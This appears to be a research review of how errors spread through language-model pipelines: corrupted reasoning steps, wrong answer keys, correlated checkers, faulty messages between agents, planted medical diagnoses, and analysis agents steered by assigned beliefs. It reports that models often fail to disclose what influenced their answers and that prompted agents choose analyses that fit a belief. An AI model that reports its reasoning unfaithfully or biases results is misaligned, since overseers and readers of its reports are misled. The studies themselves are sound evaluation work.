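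*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* proposes FactForm, a judge that accepts any answer matching the key and checks other answers against evidence retrieved using only the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, correct answers lost an average of 0.08 points with FactForm and 0.20 with a judge that saw only the key. Wrong answers received an average of 0.07 points with FactForm, compared with 0.03 from the key-only judge. FactForm helps when a key is incomplete or outdated, but it still accepts a wrong answer that matches a wrong key.

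Abstaining avoids a wrong mark but leaves the answer unscored. A judge that abstained whenever a key looked false could avoid all errors on swapped keys by marking nothing, so testers need to report how often it abstains with true keys as well as with swapped ones. Unscored answers can also distort a candidate's results. In the development tests for FactForm, 79 to 89% of the answers that earlier graders declined to judge were correct.

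A grader that reports a suspected error in the key can keep its doubt separate from the mark. Krumdick and colleagues told their human analysts to note any error in the key but to grade as if the key were right. The judge models had no separate field for such a note. With one, a tester could score the marks against the key and the notes against the correct answers, counting the wrong keys that the judge reported and the correct keys that it questioned.

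Keys can also be checked separately, before grading. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed statistics questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. This check misses wrong keys that several models agree with. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 medical questions, most chosen because leading models disagreed or every model had failed. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the 136 objections. Of the 60 upheld objections to questions on which leading models disagreed, only 4 involved keys that were simply wrong, and most involved ambiguous questions. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and hardly changed the models' ranking.

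## Corrupted steps in a model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each step they write becomes an input to the next. A tester can inject an error there too:

1. The model answers a question, and the tester saves its written reasoning.
2. The tester replaces one step with a wrong version or inserts a wrong step.
3. The tester deletes everything after that point and lets the model continue.
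4. The tester compares the final answer with the one from the uncorrupted run.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, which they called "adding mistakes", in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one of their questions, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model got 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

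With a mistake inserted into the model's reasoning, about half of its answers to algebra problems changed, but only 7% of its answers to easy science questions did, averaged over the positions of the mistake. The model got 96% of those science questions right without any written reasoning. Both figures are probably a little too high, because regenerating the rest of the reasoning can change the answer even without a mistake.

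The researchers wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer at all. If corrupting a step changes the answer, the reasoning matters, which is reassuring to someone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning. In an analysis pipeline, the same change is a failure because the model could have detected the mistake but didn't.

### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

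Reasoning models are trained to write long reasoning in which they often stop to check themselves. To test how well this works, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, injected four kinds of thought:

- uninformative rambling that mentions nothing specific to the problem
- irrelevant reasoning about a different question
- misdirecting reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) for a polynomial instead of p(8)
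- an incorrect solution to the right question, written by a weak model

The researchers put each thought at the start of the model's reasoning and left the reasoning open so the model could still change course. The main tests used five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on output from the larger DeepSeek-R1.

When asked directly whether a thought was useful, the larger models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. All the models were poor at recognising incorrect solutions, and did worse at this than at solving the same questions from scratch. These accuracies cover only unhelpful thoughts, so a model that called every thought unhelpful would score 100%.

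The models were much worse at recovering from the injected thoughts than at recognizing them. Every kind of thought lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. Larger models were no better at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts. When the researchers injected only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar trend. The 70B model continued with the irrelevant topic in 28 of 30 failures. It stopped to check itself in 29 of the 30, but only checked details within the wrong line of reasoning.

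Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Ending the injected thought with "But wait, let me think again" worked better, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect solutions and full-length misdirecting thoughts. Accuracy on these two kinds still reached at most about half its normal level.

### Recovery from a single changed step

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report far more favourable results in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They changed nine open models' own correct reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Each model then continued from the altered reasoning eight times, and they counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

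The table lists the seven changes and their median effects on reasoning length across the nine models, calculated from the study's figures.

| Change | Effect on length |
|---|---|
| Correct step written by another model | +6% |
| Wrong step | +16% |
| Random characters inserted into a step | +18% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% |
| Opening of reasoning on an unrelated topic | +35% |
| Unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% |
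| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | −37% |

Most models recovered from nearly all changes to their reasoning on maths, science and logic problems. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and larger models generally recovered better. In one experiment, where the reasoning was changed 30% of the way through, a 1.5B model recovered on 65% of problems, an 8B model on 94% and QwQ-32B on 99%.

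Interrupting a model's reasoning with a correct step is a useful control for whether the error causes the added length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about 390% more after a wrong step and 404% more after a correct one, so the extra length evidently came from the interruption itself rather than from recovering from the error.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it introduced no error. About 15% of sentences in normal reasoning express doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt helps models recover and that the paraphrase's smoother style suppresses it.

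Some of the steps meant to be wrong may have been correct. In the study's worked example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The injected step sets 500 plus the original number equal to 12 less than nine times the original, which correctly restates the problem. If the model that wrote these steps often failed to introduce an error, the recovery rates are too high.

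### Why the two studies differ

The models in the 2025 study began with a thought they had not written, often a complete solution, so they had no earlier reasoning of their own to return to. In the 2026 study, each model had usually written at least a tenth of a correct solution before the change, which in most cases altered one step.

The 2026 study also used only problems that every model had solved, and its scoring can understate the effect of a wrong step. If one lowered a model's chance of a correct answer from 100% to 80%, about 94% of problems would still count as recovered.

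Task difficulty affects the results even when the method stays the same. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the continuation ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
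|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three with reasoning training, was misled far less often than Gemma on the two harder sets, although it solved fewer of the original problems. The rates for hard reasoning are probably too high because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers wrong. When people scored a random sample of Gemma's answers, its rate for hard reasoning was 24% instead of 44%, still above the 15% for general knowledge and 0% for school maths.

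The kind of error can also matter a great deal, although Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation to difficulty. On hard arithmetic, changing a number or an operation misled Gemma in 64.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% for a false statement in words.

The two studies of reasoning models agree that models often fail to recover from irrelevant thoughts. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues found that adding "Wait" after a change made 10% of the way through raised recovery by 20.5 points when the change was an unrelated opening, but by only 0.9 points when it was a wrong step. For the first gain to be that large, the models must often have failed to recover from unrelated openings without the added word. Differences in placement, length, difficulty and scoring could together explain the rest of the disagreement between the studies. The 2025 study varied the length of the irrelevant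 thoughts, and the 2026 study varied the position of the change, but neither measured how much each difference contributes to the gap between their results.

### Hidden recovery and natural mistakes

A model can also reach the right answer without correcting its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models. On school maths problems, the three DeepSeek models finished their reasoning with a wrong result but then gave the correct answer in 55 to 78% of cases, and they openly corrected the error in less than 6%. A tester who read only the reasoning would greatly underestimate how often these models recover.

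The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report a recovery rate of at most 1.9%, but they calculate it over all questions, including those where the reasoning was right. Among the school maths questions where the reasoning was wrong, the four models still answered roughly 5 to 11% correctly. Injected errors are probably easier to overcome because they also appear in problems the model can solve, whereas natural mistakes occur mostly in problems it finds hard.

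### Wrong first steps

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the first step influences the answer most. They sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 competition maths problems, cut each off where the model first wrote "Alternatively", and asked what answer the reasoning so far supported. When that answer was wrong, the full solution's accuracy was 40% lower on average.

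This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't inject anything, and a hard problem tends to produce both a bad start and a bad finish. The gap remained when they grouped problems by difficulty, but they used three broad groups, so difficulty could still explain part of it.

They then ran an injection test in which they took a model's correct final summary, removed the sentences that revealed the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new attempt. In the corrupted version, they changed the answer's value by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7B DeepSeek model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. The corruption changed only the result and left the logic leading to it intact.

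On a separate benchmark that pairs questions with faulty first steps, the accuracy of eight open models fell by at most 11.4%. This suggests that an ordinary faulty first step reduces accuracy much less than a wrong result inserted into otherwise sound reasoning.

As a fix, the researchers had a model write 64 openings, used a second model to score them, and continued only the most promising. This cut computation by up to 70% but left accuracy about the same.

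### Wrong reasoning or a wrong stated answer

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) centres on the distinction between a faulty step and a wrong result. Solutions in maths benchmarks often end with a line such as "The answer is 24". A test that corrupts the last part of a solution usually changes that line too, so the model may simply be copying the wrong answer.

Garcia separated the two by giving models complete solutions to school maths problems in four versions. Qwen 2.5 3B judged 300 problems in each version, with these accuracies:

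| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **Wrong reasoning** | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Changing only the answer line lowered accuracy by 60 points, while changing only the reasoning lowered it by 5. When the reasoning was correct and the answer line was wrong, the model gave the stated wrong answer 56% of the time. Qwen3-8B showed almost the same pattern on 150 problems per version, with accuracies of 1.00, 0.35, 0.99 and 0.05.

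Garcia's conclusion that reasoning matters far less than the answer line holds when that line is correct, because the model can then copy it. When the line is wrong, sound reasoning raises the 3B model's accuracy from 0.02 to 0.40, so the model does use the reasoning, though not reliably.

The results after removing the answer line support the main point. With the line, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. Without the line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, and corrupting the middle third lowered it the most, by 6 points.

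The position of a wrong answer also affects how often a model follows it. A 7B model followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution and 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question. Whether the model wrote the solution itself does not seem to matter, since the 3B model followed a wrong last line 69% of the time after its own reasoning and 63% of the time after reasoning supplied by the benchmark.

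### Which conclusions this weakens

The critique mainly affects claims about which part of a finished solution matters most. Garcia presents one experiment as a repeat of the 2023 protocol, and its finding about position changes when the answer line is removed. But Lanham and colleagues had the model rewrite everything after the mistake, including the conclusion. If the mistake changed the answer by altering the later reasoning, that is the effect they set out to measure. Their comparison between algebra and easy science is therefore largely unaffected.

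Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) make a more vulnerable claim in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, that steps beyond 70 to 85% of the reasoning contribute little. They compared a model's confidence after complete, sound reasoning and after reasoning cut off at a wrong step. On school maths problems, the most influential step was the fifth of six. A step that late may well contain the result, so the claim needs a check that separates the effect of the result from the effect of the calculation.

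The injection test by Liao and colleagues has the same weakness, because it changes the value of the answer. The incorrect thoughts and the full-length misdirecting thoughts in Yang, Lee and colleagues also have this weakness, since they can end with a stated final answer. The short irrelevant thoughts usually stop well before any conclusion, so the critique hardly applies to the finding that larger models recover from them less well.

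Jia and Mu used one kind of false step that confidently asserts a wrong answer. Other kinds, such as steps that contradict a fact, misled Gemma at broadly similar rates on the hard reasoning set, so copying a stated answer can't fully explain Gemma's errors there.

### Larger models and reasoning models

In Garcia's tests, larger models were generally less likely to follow a wrong last line. The table compares five models, each given 100 problems with correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line.

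| Model | Followed the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1% |

The two 14B models gave different results, so size is not the only factor. The newer one, Qwen3 14B, still followed the wrong answer 48% of the time when the last line was more forceful. Reasoning training did not protect the 7B DeepSeek model, but Garcia tested no reasoning model above 14B and no model above 32B.

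One result suggests the problem may disappear when a model reasons afresh before answering. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, corrupting the last third of the solution caused no errors in 100 problems, even with the answer line included. Without the line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Garcia counts this as support for the critique, but if the critique were right, the loss would be larger with the line than without it.

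It is therefore reasonable to distrust small-model tests that don't separate the answer from the reasoning, but there is little evidence that this flaw affects tests of large reasoning models.

### Steps that come from outside

Jia and Mu suggest that their method can stand in for tool results, retrieved documents and other agents' notes. The similarity is that the model has to continue from a wrong step it did not write. But an analysis pipeline usually labels those inputs as a scanner's note or a search result, whereas an injected step looks like the model's own work.

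The label can matter. In the experiment described earlier, models corrected a wrong claim more often when it seemed to come from a user or a tool. *Prefill awareness* is a model's ability to tell inserted text from its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes detection, in which the model correctly identifies the inserted text when asked, from resistance, in which it returns to its usual behaviour without necessarily noticing the insertion. A pipeline needs resistance, which testers can't measure just by asking the model whether the text looks foreign.

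Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer can't replace testing it with corrupted steps. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) injected hints into the reasoning of three models, then asked them to explain their changed answers. In over 90% of cases with extreme hints, the models did not mention the injected reasoning.

Maths problems also make recovery easier than in many pipelines, because the question contains everything needed to refute a wrong step. Most of these tests start from reasoning that led to a correct answer, so they measure whether a model resists errors but not whether it accepts corrections. To measure that, a tester would have to insert correct steps into faulty reasoning.

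Garcia's design is easy to adapt to a pipeline whose intermediate inputs contain both reasons and a conclusion, such as a reviewer's report that ends with "safe". The tester can corrupt the reasons, the conclusion, or both. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests a judge of maths solutions in a similar way. In one version it changes only the final answer, and in another it replaces the correct value with the same wrong number throughout, so that the reasoning appears to support the wrong conclusion. To find out how much the stated source of an error matters, the tester could present the same error once as the model's own reasoning and once as a tool's report. Presenting it as the model's own reasoning requires a model whose reasoning outsiders can edit, which is why Yang, Lee and colleagues could not include OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

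## Errors passed through several models

When several models work in sequence, each one has a chance to catch an error made earlier. In the simplest model of such a chain, each of k later stages catches the error with probability q, whatever the other stages do. The error then survives with this probability:

P(survival) = (1 − q)^k

If q is 0.5 and k is 3, the result is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Three mediocre checks would stop seven errors out of eight.

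The formula assumes that every error is equally hard to catch. If each stage instead catches 90% of the easier half of the errors and 10% of the harder half, the average catch rate is still 50%, but the share of errors that get past all three stages is 0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³, or 36.5%. The first stage catches half of all errors, and most of those it misses are hard ones. The second stage therefore catches only 18% of the errors that reach it, and the third catches 11%.

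Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a general calculation of how many errors survive repeated checks when the checks tend to miss the same ones. In one example, half of the answers are initially correct, and each check lets through 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. Adding more of the same checkers will not remove errors that they never catch. Han also advises testers to measure catch rates on the pipeline's own errors, because a checker can be good at finding planted errors and still miss the ones that its own model family tends to make.

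Using a different company's model as the checker helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. After adjusting for accuracy, coming from the same company raised this agreement by only 2 percentage points, and by 7 points in a larger dataset of 349 models. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models misjudged the same quantities in the same direction, and detected no difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

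The formula also leaves out new errors that a stage makes itself. Checking the stage's input cannot remove these errors, as *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) points out.

### When a stage sees only the previous output

Independence also fails when later stages lack the information they need to find an error. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split the solving of 120 maths word problems into four stages: extracting the facts, setting up the calculation, computing the answer and formatting it. Each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. They then added a false step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output.

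With the model Phi-4, the pipeline solved 83% of the problems without the fault and 19% with it. When the three later stages could also see the original problem, accuracy with the fault rose to 58%, while accuracy without it hardly changed. Replacing the faulty message with a line that contained no information raised accuracy by another 21 points, so the faulty message still lowered accuracy even when the model had all the information it needed to refute it.

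The result for Qwen3-14B is less clear. Showing it the problem raised accuracy by 39 points with the fault, but also by 30 points without it. Much of the gain came from recovering accuracy lost by splitting up the task. Without the fault, three of the four models did worse in this pipeline than when they solved the problem in a single call.

Adding a model to inspect the messages did not help when that model was not given the problem, and it changed no answers with either Qwen model. Across the four models, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector was given the problem. Passing on the full message history instead works poorly because the history includes the faulty message. The planted error stated a final answer, which models readily copy, so these figures may not hold for subtler errors.

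Evidence that contradicts an error cannot prevent a failure if no model uses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed agent runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

### Altered figures in a financial report

*The Hallucination Snowball* describes the propagation of a false claim as a first-order Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. The claim starts as a raw figure, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally becomes undetectable.

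The study tested this with four models in sequence: a researcher that extracted figures from company filings, an analyst that calculated changes and ratios, a writer that turned them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer that checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings. After the first stage, the study altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

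GPT-4o then checked each stage's output for suspicious claims, without access to the correct figures. A separate program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The reviewer made little difference, since it mostly edited the text.

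Both the type of figure and the stage mattered. The altered figures were easiest to find in the researcher's output, which four other models examined.

| Model | Dollar amounts (270) | Other large numbers (27) | Percentages (49) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 37% | 71% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 56% | 98% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 85% | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86% | 81% | 98% | 87% |

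A large change to a percentage often looks absurd, but a company's costs can be 13% too high and still look normal. The study does not report how often these models flagged correct figures, so their results may differ partly because some models flag figures more readily, whether or not the figures are wrong.

### A final check or a check at every stage

In a second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash performed all four roles in three versions of the pipeline. Without any check, 60.7% of the altered figures survived into the final report. When a program checked the final report against reference values, 58.4% survived. When the program checked every handoff and sent corrections to the next model, 16.2% survived.

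The paired counts support the last result. Of the 346 figures, 47 survived both with no check and with a check at every handoff, 163 survived only with no check, and 9 survived only with the checks. The study's appendix swaps the labels on the last two counts, but the labels used here match the totals of 210 figures surviving with no check (47 + 163, or 60.7% of 346) and 56 with the checks (47 + 9, or 16.2%).

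*The Hallucination Snowball* concludes that the timing of a check in a pipeline matters more than whether there is one. The experiment does not establish this, because the final check could only detect errors, not correct them. The share of errors that survived was therefore bound to be close to the share with no check. In the first experiment, a similar program still found 67.1% of the altered figures at the last stage. A final check that could send the report back for correction would probably have let far fewer than 58.4% of the errors survive.

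Better evidence supports checking early. In this pipeline, the check after the first stage caught 75.4% of the altered figures, and adding the two later checks raised that to only 76.9%.

The independence assumption also fails here. Individually, the three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the figures. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%, of the figures, but all three missed 23.1%. The second and third checks caught only about 6% of the figures that the first had missed, compared with the 57% expected under independence. This overlap is unsurprising because the checks were three copies of the same program, and a number in a format that one copy can't handle can get past them all.

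The study compares the predicted 10.6% with the 16.2% that survived. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because a figure can disappear from a report without any check catching it, as more than a third did in the unchecked pipeline.

In about a third of the cases where an error was caught, the next model removed the false figure without adding the correct one. The share of reports free of altered figures rose from 20.0% with the final check to 68.6% with a check at every handoff, but the average quality rating fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. The rating measured internal consistency, so a coherent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate report with a figure missing.

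### Faults in messages between agents

Errors can also enter while one agent's output is on its way to another. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults into messages during 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They lost or delayed messages, replayed old ones, removed part of the content or changed its meaning. They did this at three points:

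- requests telling an agent what to do
- observations returned by a tool or website
- evidence handed to the agent that verifies the result or makes the decision

They left the initial task message alone, because a fault there could stop the run from starting.

Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 89.4% had a recorded effect on later steps and 80.2% ended in failure. In 1,457 runs, the fault affected later steps but the task still succeeded. The failure rate includes tasks that would have failed anyway, so Zhou and colleagues looked separately at cases where a matched run without the fault succeeded. Their results depended heavily on how the agents were connected.

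In the sequential structure, evidence passed from a worker to a verifier and then to a decision-maker. In the hierarchical structure, a supervisor delegated the work and judged the evidence. In both structures, faults caused about 97% of otherwise successful runs to fail. A third, flat structure also sent a copy of the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker, and 37 to 62% of such runs failed, depending on the model.

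Much of the flat structure's advantage comes from an intact backup, because a copy of the evidence left the worker before the fault could affect it. When evidence messages were lost, the flat structure succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others. When the fault occurred before the worker produced its evidence, the difference was less than one point. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19 to 27% of failed runs, while replacing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

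The effect of losing information at a given step depended on whether the agents could obtain it again. In website administration tasks, the sequential and hierarchical structures still succeeded in 35 to 76% of runs after losing an observation, because the worker often looked at the site again. They never succeeded after losing the evidence handoff, which came after the worker had finished. In the discussion-forum, software and office tasks, where the agents had no later chance to collect the evidence, every run that lost a request or an observation failed.

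The most harmful type of error depended on the task. In the flat structure, changed content caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software runs. Missing content caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software runs. Some of these failures reflect strict scoring, since some tasks required the expected evidence as well as the right answer. In one forum task, the answer was correct but the run counted as a failure because three evidence fields were missing.

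Missing content was also the hardest fault to notice. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by missing content gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 26.3% for changed content and none for lost evidence messages. A message with missing content can still look complete to the agent receiving it.

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of repair. One resent lost messages and ignored duplicates, which fixed delivery faults. The other checked the evidence and collected it again, which fixed faults in its content. Each rescued runs that the other could not, but recovery required a source that the fault had not reached. In the sequential structure, the combined repairs rescued all 18 runs when the fault corrupted only the first evidence message, and none when it also corrupted the replacement.

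### False information given to one agent or to all

A false statement does more harm when every agent receives it than when only one does. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave factual errors to three Qwen models arranged in six ways, including voting, debate and rounds of feedback. When the error was in the agents' shared input, which left no agent with a correct version to compare it with, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

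The effect also depended on how the agents were connected. Shared errors cut Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh of interconnected agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback. The most accurate of the three models still lost 21 to 33 points, so performing better on clean inputs did not make it resistant to false ones.

The researchers also tried to predict the effect on the whole system from measurements of individual agents. They ran each workflow with and without the error and scored how much every agent's input and output changed. For two agents in a row, their prediction is:

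change in final output ≈ M₂ × A₂ × M₁ × A₁ × initial change

A describes how incoming changes affect an agent's input, and M describes how a change in that input affects the agent's output. If the first agent passed on 60% of a change and the second passed on 50%, 30% would reach the second agent's output. Where several paths meet, their contributions add up. The full version uses matrices to track factual errors, invented content, unfaithful use of sources and irrelevant material separately.

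This method ranked conditions well by how strongly they responded to errors, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored the intermediate steps. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the response, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It predicts changes in content, which may or may not make the final answer wrong.

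Comparisons between types of error are less certain because the model that scored the changes was more reliable on some types than others. Its agreement with two stronger models, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for invented content.

### Unconfirmed diagnoses in medical notes

Language models now both write and read medical records, so a model can use another model's mistake as evidence. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this with records from 300 hospital admissions. For each record, they chose a diagnosis it did not contain. Qwen3.8-27B reworded a passage from the notes, then added the diagnosis as an unconfirmed possibility. A second model, Gemma-4-26B, read the whole record and summarised the patient's stay.

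The reworded passage without the diagnosis served as a matched control. The researchers counted the diagnosis as propagated only if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control.

| Model writing the summary | Diagnosis often found with the patient's main illness | Diagnosis rarely found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Five other models | 5.8–31.2% | 2.5–23.9% |

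The difference between Gemma's two rates was not statistically significant. The summaries from all six models almost always included the diagnosis as a possibility. No model stated it as confirmed in more than 0.6% of its summaries for any type of diagnosis. The prompt probably contributed to this, since it instructed the models to keep any uncertainty as it was expressed in the notes.

That instruction also makes it less clear that the second model failed. The model could not examine the patient, and a possible diagnosis in the record gave it a reason to mention one. The two models rated most accurate on unaltered records passed on the most errors, and the model rated least accurate passed on the fewest. A model that summarises more faithfully may therefore pass on more of the errors in a record. This makes it important to check a note before it enters the record, while someone can still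 compare it with the original observations.

Longer insertions may also spread more easily. When Nemotron rather than Qwen wrote the false passages, Gemma propagated only 10.2% of the related diagnoses. Nemotron typically added 5 or 6 words, compared with 16 for Qwen. Insertions of 7 to 12 words spread at almost the same rate whichever model wrote them, although these groups were small.

Overall quality scores did not reflect the change. The researchers compared summaries of altered and control records on similarity to a doctor's summary and on ratings of accuracy, coverage and overall usefulness. Only 2 of 70 comparisons were statistically significant, fewer than the three or four expected by chance.

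One reason is that most summaries did not include the added diagnosis. If a quarter of them included it and each lost half a point for accuracy, the average would fall by only about 0.12 on the five-point scale. Gemma's average for related diagnoses fell by 0.12, which was within the margin of error. The scoring instructions also told the judge not to penalise details missing from the doctor's summary unless they contradicted it or were clearly implausible, so an unconfirmed diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned could easily pass. Asking a judge model about the specific diagnosis worked much better, and its decisions on whether the diagnosis had propagated matched a clinician's in 22 of 24 cases.

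The clinician also found that only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses were errors, and judged most of the others reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 had propagated, and five of those seven seemed likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Because the researchers had chosen the cases so that half showed propagation, these numbers can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs.

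Model-written notes lowered accuracy even without a planted diagnosis, though by less. When AI summaries of earlier notes made up half of the record, Gemma's rated accuracy was 0.47 points lower than with the same amount of text copied from human notes. Having a model reword the copied notes made almost no difference, so the harm came from the summaries' content, not their style.

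## Wrong beliefs given to a model that analyses data

A planted diagnosis spreads when the next model copies it into a summary, but a false belief can change a data analysis without appearing in the output. An analyst has to decide which variables to use, which people and years to include, and what kind of statistical model to fit. Several choices are usually defensible, and they can lead to different results. If a language model is told what the answer probably is, it can favour the choices that lead to that answer, or try many and report one that fits. Unlike an opinion on a single case, such a belief can influence hundreds of small decisions, and the estimate in the final report still looks ordinary.

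Human analysts face the same problem. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

### Opposite beliefs about the same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposite beliefs on four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the ratio between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

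Each belief took up one short paragraph of the prompt. In the immigration test, half the agents had the role of a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and thinks that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other half had the role of a scientist who wants looser laws and thinks that immigration may increase that support. Both groups were asked for a rigorous analysis but not for a particular result.

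For each question, 20 agents received each belief. An agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with access to the results of earlier rounds. It then chose one of its 100 specifications (complete sets of analytical choices) as its finding.

The immigration estimates give the change in the probability that a person supports government welfare when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Agents with the pro-immigration belief reported estimates 0.020 (two percentage points) higher on average. Among 42 human teams with a stated view on immigration, the gap was 0.028. The agents' results also followed their beliefs on the other three questions. The immigration gap appeared again when the researchers used a different agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, and when they fixed in advance which quantity every agent had to estimate.

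The gap between the two groups of agents is stronger evidence about how beliefs affect results than the gap between human teams. Only the prompt differed between the groups of agents, whereas human teams with different views may also differ in training or method. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) points out that earlier studies of human analysts, including the first analysis of the immigration project, found only a weak link between beliefs and results.

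The agents differed from one another in apparent certainty far more than the human teams did. The gap in the Z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. A Z-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 counts as statistically significant.

### A test in which both beliefs are false

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration in the real data, so the gap shows that beliefs matter but not which agents were wrong. Miao and colleagues therefore repeated the test after randomly shuffling the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year. They left the welfare answers and the other country figures in place. Any link between immigration and welfare attitudes in the shuffled data is due to chance, so any significant effect an agent reports is a false positive.

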